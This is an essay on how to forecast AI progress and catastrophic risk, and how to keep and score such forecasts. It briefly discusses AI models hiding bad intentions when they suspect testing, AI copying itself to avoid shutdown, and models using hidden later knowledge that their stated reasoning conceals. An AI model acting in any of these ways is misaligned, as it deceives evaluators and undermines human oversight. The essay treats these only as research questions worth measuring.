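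With 169 participants, an observed correlation of zero has a margin of error of about 0.15, so the tournament couldn't have distinguished a correlation of 0.11 from zero. If the reliabilities were as low as in this example, the true correlation could have been as strong as 0.5.

The institute's summary doesn't give the reliability of its accuracy scores, but it could plausibly be low because only 38 questions had resolved. If it were 0.1, to take an illustrative figure, it would take about 1,370 similar questions to reach 0.8. The intelligence tournaments had much more data. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events and reports that skill was surprisingly consistent over time.

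To test whether short-run forecasting skill carries over to long-run questions, researchers need long-run forecasts whose outcomes they can check. Even a strong correlation between short-run accuracy and concern about long-run risks would show only that accurate forecasters tend to be more or less worried than others, and they could all be wrong about those risks.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of this kind in 1988 and 1997. People estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers, or that their borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last deadline passed in 2022.

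Experts on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, compared with 0.057 for other participants. The experts also beat a formula that used the true share of countries that acquired nuclear weapons in each period, a figure nobody could have known in advance. On border changes, the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

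These results make it hard to argue that forecasting 25 years ahead is always hopeless. They also offer a little support for using short-run results as a guide. Accuracy fell faster on the topic where experts had no short-run advantage, though the comparison covers only two topics.

The study has other limitations. Only 15 of the forecasters counted as proliferation experts, and most people rushed through the nuclear questions in about an hour. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also found that the experts' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

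Tetlock chose to ask which countries would have nuclear weapons and whether borders would move because these things change slowly and have known causes, which gave forecasters a fair chance of predicting them. AI has been changing quickly, and people disagree about what would cause a catastrophe. The nuclear experts' success is therefore a reason to keep collecting long-run forecasts about AI, but it doesn't justify trusting the ones we have.

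People can immediately check whether the numbers in a long-run forecast are consistent. A constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year implies a 63% chance over a century, so someone who gives 1% for each year and 1% for the whole century has made a mistake, whatever happens. A 20% chance of an AI catastrophe between 2026 and 2100 amounts to about 0.3% a year if the danger is constant. A forecaster who finds 20% reasonable and 0.3% absurd, or the reverse, should reconsider or explain why the danger will change.

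### Early questions that would change people's minds

Since the century's outcomes are so far away, researchers have looked for nearer events that should change people's estimates of long-run risk. An event is useful for this if its outcome is uncertain and learning it would change those estimates a lot.

Suppose Nadia puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the chance of a serious warning sign by 2030 at 20%. If the sign appears, she will raise her catastrophe estimate to 30%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 5%. On average, learning whether it appears will move her estimate by 8 points (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5). Another event would raise her estimate to 90%, but she gives it only a 0.1% chance of happening. Learning whether it happened would move her estimate by about 0.16 points on average, so that question is much less useful.

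McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this idea to search for better questions about AI. They asked 21 experts and three highly skilled general forecasters which events would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimate of the extinction risk.

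The researchers compared some of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. They scored each question by how much information its answer would give about whether extinction occurs, as a percentage of the information from learning that outcome directly. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = 0.025).

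The highest-scoring questions were mostly about serious harm. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems would severely restrict people's lives, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. It scored 3.55%. The highest-scoring popular question, which was whether a project to align superintelligent AI would succeed, scored 0.28%.

The ninefold gain is small in absolute terms because it started from a very small number. Even the question about frozen assets would give these forecasters less than 4% of the information they want. The popular questions were also a weak comparison, because nobody had designed them to predict extinction. The ratings came from only eight people, most of whom were sceptical about AI risk. The experts they compared themselves with preferred questions about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI.

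A deeper problem is that the superforecasters were predicting their own reactions. After a warning sign, someone who had promised to triple their estimate might decide that the event wasn't so serious. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival groups agree in advance how far they will change their minds and let others check whether they do. McCaslin and colleagues' questions will make such a check possible starting in 2030.

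### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one in April and May 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for questions that would bring them closer together. The typical sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the typical worried participant for 31.

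At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement.

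The participants found questions that mattered to both groups. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But one of their best short-term questions was expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points.

The arithmetic of probability explains part of this. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance and some warning event a 10% chance. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate can't logically rise above 1.2%, because the original 0.12% already includes every future in which both happen. For the estimate to jump to 20%, the sceptic must have given the event a chance of 0.6% or less. So any event that would win sceptics over must be one they thought very unlikely.

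The two groups also disagreed mostly about what happens after 2030. Both gave AI about a 90% chance of surpassing people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Evidence from the next few years can do little to resolve that disagreement.

One reader of the institute's results thought the failure to persuade the sceptics was strong evidence against the worried group's view. The reader reasoned that if an argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the usual doubts about long, complicated arguments. Another reader had suggested that anyone predicting a break with history will need a longer argument than someone predicting more of the same.

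The sceptics' reaction is some evidence, but weaker than the first reader suggests, because the superforecasters earned their good records mainly in geopolitics. The institute also found worried participants through its funder and the effective altruism community, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, so we cannot tell whether the groups disagreed because of their expertise, their forecasting skill or how the institute chose them.

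### Reciprocal scoring

Researchers can also score people on how well they predict other forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a method for this called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other team's median answer. The teams can get their scores within days, even if the question is about engineered pandemics over the next 25 years.

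The method relies on each team expecting the other to study the evidence carefully and give its best estimate, because each team's best strategy is then to do the same. It fails if the teams secretly agree on an answer, or if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy and say 50%. Organisers therefore have to keep the teams apart and choose people who will make an effort.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. People randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that the method can motivate people to forecast carefully.

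The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it can't reveal a mistake that both teams share. Suppose the 2022 tournament had used it, and one superforecaster privately thought AI had a 16% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025, while the others thought the chance was about 2%. To score well, that person would have had to predict 2%, the other team's likely answer. Anyone who answered 16% would have had a poor score for three years, until AI won the gold medal.

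Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recognise the danger. They call the method a "silver standard" and recommend trusting it only where it also helps to predict real outcomes. Researchers can check this for short-run questions, but not yet for the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The method could also be unfair to one side. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk had overestimated how worried others were, so they would have received worse scores whether or not they were right about AI.

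## Keeping records that can be learned from

Many arguments over old AI forecasts would have been shorter if the forecaster had recorded one or two more details. Nobody can now tell what probability Amodei had in mind for AI-written code, or what McLau expected for 2026. Forecasters today can avoid leaving the same gaps.

### What to write down

The table shows a complete entry for an invented forecast, as it might look in mid-2027. The forecast bears on whether AI models hide bad intentions when they suspect they are being tested, or misbehave to please researchers. Suppressing their internal signs of suspicion should make them behave worse only if they are hiding bad intentions.

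| Field | Entry | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Suppressing these signs will raise the share of scenarios in which the model breaks its instructions by at least 5 percentage points | Does a tiny increase count? |
| Date made | 1 December 2026 | Did the forecaster already know the result? |
| Probability | 40% | Was this a prediction or only a worry? |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 | Has it failed, or not happened yet? |
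| Conditions | Someone tests a model released in 2027, and suppressing an unrelated signal raises the share by less than 1 point; otherwise the forecast is void | Did the procedure simply damage the model? Does "nobody checked" mean "no"? |
| Resolution source | The first such test by the UK AI Security Institute or, failing that, by the model's developer | Which of several conflicting tests counts? |
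| Who decides | Two outside researchers with opposite views, and a third to break ties | Did the forecaster go easy on the forecast? |
| Reasons | Suppression had this effect in some 2025 tests, but companies may since have trained it away | Which belief was wrong? |
| Planned change of mind | "Yes" raises the probability that leading models hide bad intentions from 30% to 60%, and "no" lowers it to 10% | Did the theory ever imply anything about this test? |
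| Comparison forecast | 25%, by Laplace's rule, if one of six earlier tests found a rise this large | Was the question easy? |
| Revisions | 3 May 2027: 55%, after a test of an older model found a 9-point rise | Which forecast should a grader score? |

The planned updates must average out to the current forecast, weighted by the chance of each result. Here they do, because a 40% chance of moving to 60% and a 60% chance of moving to 10% average out to the original 30%. If a forecaster instead planned to move to 60% after a "yes" and stay at 30% after a "no", the average would be 42%, and anyone could point out the mistake before the test.

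It also helps to say when the answer to a forecasting question becomes final. Epoch AI first graded the AI 2025 survey using a top OSWorld score of 66.3%, which it later corrected to 72.6%. The correction doubled the error of the median forecast, which was 60%. The final RE-Bench score came from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Neither problem was anyone's fault, but a forecaster could reasonably dispute either score.

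### Choosing questions

A set of forecasts should include some questions for which rival views imply different answers. In the invented entry, the planned updates imply an 80% chance of "yes" if leading models hide bad intentions and about a 23% chance if they don't. Either answer would shift the odds between those views by a factor of more than three. Questions on which the views agree can still help measure calibration.

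If forecasters choose every question themselves, they'll tend to pick subjects they know well. A rule for choosing questions can prevent this. For example, each January a group could collect every dated claim in three companies' safety reports and draw thirty at random.

AI can now produce forecasting questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write questions from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts. The agents wrote 14,073, and the researchers kept 1,499 after filtering and removing duplicates. Each had the top rating for quality, clarity and how easily an AI could resolve it. Requiring that rating is a good way to remove vague questions, but it would probably also remove most questions about what AI systems want. A group that cares about those questions should reserve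 places for them in its set and pay people to judge the answers.

Questions about benchmarks need a plan for when the benchmark stops being useful. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on three generations of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which AI has to work out unfamiliar rules. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on them, so even the newest can't measure further progress by the best models. Older generations can also hide large differences between models. Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model, scored 96.5% on the first generation, close to GPT-6.2, but 2.55% on the third.

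A forecaster can name a successor to a test in advance and say when to switch, perhaps once the best score passes 90%. Someone should then run the same models on both tests for a while, to separate a change in AI from a change in the test. The record should also give the test's version. The AI Futures Project shortened its estimate of how long time horizons take to double partly because METR's new version of the measure showed a faster trend than the old one.

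Sometimes a discontinued measure will have no successor. A backup source, such as an outside panel's judgment of whether a model would have met the old standard, could have kept the survey question about OpenAI's discontinued persuasion rating answerable. Forecasters should also check whether a benchmark has a maximum score. Epoch AI estimates that the highest possible score on RE-Bench is about 1.82, but some respondents forecast higher scores.

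### Where to keep forecasts

| Method | What it preserves | What it tends to lose | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | The original words and their source | Probabilities and reasons | People nobody thinks to quote |
| Private log | Tentative views and frank reasons | Proof that the author deleted nothing | Everyone else, until the author publishes it |
| Bet | Exact terms agreed by two opponents | Most of their reasoning | People who can't spare the money |
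| Prediction market | A dated price for as long as trading lasts | Who believed what, and why | People whose government or employer forbids trading |
| Standing panel | The same people's answers over time | Anything the organisers didn't ask | People the organisers didn't invite |

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) is part of a public registry that numbers claims by well-known people and links those claims to news. In August it linked a claim by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about training radiologists to an article about how AI had changed radiologists' jobs without replacing them. It also links to archived copies of the articles, so the evidence survives if a publisher edits or deletes a page.

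Private logs suit researchers who aren't ready to defend a guess in public. To prove later that they haven't changed an entry, they can post a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can recompute from the original file. But someone could post hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. It's safer to post a hash of the whole log every few months and eventually release all of it.

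Market prices are valuable because hindsight can't change them. *Hindcast* (2026) uses old prices to compare AI forecasts with what people believed before an outcome was known. Markets are much worse at the conditional claims common in alignment writing. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that a market has to refund everyone if the condition isn't met, and that few people want to trade on such questions. Even a popular conditional market could be misleading. If companies mostly delay models that already look dangerous, traders might correctly expect more accidents after delays, even though the delays prevent some accidents.

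Bets and markets are also poorly suited to recording predictions of human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. A panel avoids this problem by paying people for their time. One good example is Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists expert, public and AI probabilities for political events side by side, with the AI systems' reasons and the status of each question. It also warns that the forecasts were made on different dates, so later forecasters may have seen more news.

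Each method has limits, so a sensible approach is to log all forecasts privately and copy the important ones to a public registry or panel. Bets are most useful when two people keep disagreeing and want to find out whether their disagreement is about anything observable.

### Reviewing the record

Reviewers should score forecasts on fixed dates. If they wait until something prompts them, they'll usually score just after AI has surprised people, when the cautious forecasters look worst. The yearly grading in the State of AI Report avoids this. Somebody other than the forecaster should make the final scoring decisions, especially about which questions to drop, since dropping old misses can raise a grade without any new evidence about AI.

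After scoring, the reviewer should write down which belief produced each large error, because that is much more useful than recording the outcome alone. Epoch AI did this for the survey question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The median respondent thought this only 30% likely, but OpenAI did raise the rating. A model could earn the higher rating either by helping experts develop a new kind of threat or by helping people with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued that new threats would be hard for AI to develop, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. Their mistake was to underestimate how much AI could help people with little training.

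This worked because some people had explained their forecasts. The explanations were less helpful for revenue, where Epoch AI wondered whether respondents had confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue, two clearly referred to revenue for the whole year, and 22 were too vague to tell. One sentence giving the starting figure and the expected growth would have been enough to show which a respondent meant.

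Some forecasters record which of their own beliefs turned out to be mistaken. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that sells AI forecasts, says they are now close. He explains that he had doubted models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but then they began solving important open problems in mathematics. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor identifies his mistake more briefly: "I underestimated LLM progress, especially from reasoning models."

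Reviewers should allow bad luck as an explanation, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will miss one in five predictions made with 80% confidence. They should also examine successful predictions. A forecaster who expected an AI company's revenue to triple because of advertising, and saw it triple because of programming tools, still has reasoning to correct despite a perfect score.

### AI as a grader

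Checking outcomes takes time. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert who needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI help. At that rate, resolving all 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours. The researchers instead had three AI agents look up each answer and a fourth settle disagreements.

The expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors. Two were plain mistakes. In the other two, the system answered questions it should have annulled because no acceptable source existed. Only three of the 100 questions needed annulling, and the system missed two of them. The first three agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions by themselves.

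An error rate of 4% is good enough for most purposes, but alignment questions are often the kind that need annulling. People could concentrate on the questions where the AI graders disagree. This experiment had 131 of them, which would take a person about 28 hours to review. This wouldn't catch mistakes that all the graders make, so someone should also check a random sample of the rest. A company's model shouldn't be the only judge of whether that company's models misbehaved.

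### AI as a forecaster

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, at least on the kinds of questions researchers usually test them on. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, which takes half of its questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and half from forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from forecasting sites. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated that parity would come in November.

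The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two groups. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked mostly alone and barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable because teamwork and frequent updating helped distinguish superforecasters in the intelligence tournaments. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

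The AI systems also had help, because ForecastBench shows participants a recent market price for each question taken from a forecasting site. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what someone would score by submitting that price, and found that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard had done no better. Without this comparison, many of them would look skilful. Dominus also noticed that the superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the scale depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is. A record should therefore keep the raw forecasts and outcomes as well as any published score.

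Metaculus runs a fairer race, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions. The professionals' answers stay hidden from the AI systems. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the score is

100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A negative score means the professionals did better. The average was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the average had risen to −1.25, or about 1% less probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. The professionals' lead in both 2026 rounds was small enough to be due to chance, although four professionals each beat every AI system in the summer.

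One AI system scored slightly better than the people on some ForecastBench questions, while the people scored slightly better on Metaculus. Neither gap is statistically significant. The Metaculus result deserves more weight because everyone answered the same questions at about the same time.

AI forecasters are weaker on the questions that matter most here. Alexander reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that experts still thought them worse than superforecasters on the conditional ones. Like people, they also tend to underestimate AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Metaculus may encourage this tendency by telling its own AI systems, in their prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

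### Tests on past questions

Waiting for new questions to resolve is slow, so researchers often test AI forecasters on ones that have already resolved. The AI may already have the answers to these. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can happen.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. One test used questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" couldn't have resolved until 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". Search results can also reveal what happened later. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about American politics, though few people connected the date with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. The date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data can also be wrong by a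 few months.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly removes the advantage of knowing it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only information from before 2023. The instruction removed 48% of the advantage they had on questions whose answers could have been in their training data. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had later training data, had a Brier score of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1 (lower is better). On questions that neither could have seen, their scores were closer, at 0.23 and 0.21. Reading the models' reasoning didn't help detect the use of later information, because reasoning that never mentioned later events could still lead to a suspiciously good forecast.

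Training a model not to use later knowledge works better than instructing it not to. In *TEMPO* (2026), training cut the use of later knowledge from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on tasks about shares, salaries and court cases. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) instead estimates how much leaked answers inflate a model's score, by comparing its errors on questions from before and after its training data ends. It adjusts for how hard the questions are using, for example, human forecasts from the time.

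The most reliable method is to train a model only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models with yearly training cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Someone could ask the 2016 version the questions that AI Impacts asked researchers that year, or ask the 2023 version how likely an AI-generated song was to reach the top ten. The answers would provide comparison forecasts that nobody collected at the time, without relying on people who know what happened.

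For now, these models are weak competition for forecasters. DatedGPT's models have 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have 4 billion and only approach the abilities of other small models. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the accuracy of their dated models as a lower bound on what was predictable. Beating such a model is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but losing to one is a reason to doubt it.

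*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) uses a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931 to measure how surprising later events would have been. Unfamiliar words may account for part of that surprise, so it isn't the same as the probability that an event would happen.

### Objections to keeping score

Keeping these records takes time that researchers could spend on making AI safer, which is a good reason not to fill in eleven fields for every casual prediction. Ten carefully chosen forecasts a year would probably take a working day or two, and AI can draft the wording and look up most of the outcomes. A researcher whose plans depend on when AI will automate research, or on whether models hide their intentions, can spare that much time to find out if their beliefs about these questions are wrong.

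A more serious problem is that clear forecasts give critics something to attack. In a forum argument about Cotra's biological-anchors model, one participant complained that a critic who had publicly made no clear predictions was mocking people who had. Someone else replied that Yudkowsky, at least, had gone on record. Yudkowsky had written that naming particular years was harmful and that his probabilities might be worse than his intuitions, but he conceded that he seemed to expect advanced AI well before 2050. That shows which side of Cotra's estimate he was on, but it isn't enough to score his forecast properly.

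People have a reason to be vague if only those who give numbers can be shown publicly to be wrong. Organisers of forecasting exercises can reduce this problem by inviting people with different views to answer the same questions and listing those who decline. They can also let junior researchers answer under pseudonyms and delay publishing the answers. Funders could reward people for keeping complete records, including honest accounts of their errors, rather than for scoring well. People could still quote a bad forecast out of context, so some researchers may reasonably keep their logs private for a few years.

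Scorekeeping can also draw attention to whatever is easy to score. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions were priced within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders were already nearly certain of the answers. Good Judgment warns that forecasting becomes "a parlor game" when the questions don't come from people with decisions to make. One remedy is to start from decisions, such as whether to fund a line of research, and ask what evidence would change them. Groups should also publish a list of important questions they couldn't make precise, so that readers don't assume the scored questions cover everything that matters.

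Finally, some people think the field should build better explanations of AI and worry less about predicting dates. They point out that someone living before the industrial revolution would have gained more from understanding which industries would change first than from guessing the year it would begin. They are right that a good forecasting score can't replace an explanation, because a forecaster can do well for years by extending a trend without understanding it. But saying which industries would change first is also a prediction, and someone who made it could have learned from being wrong.
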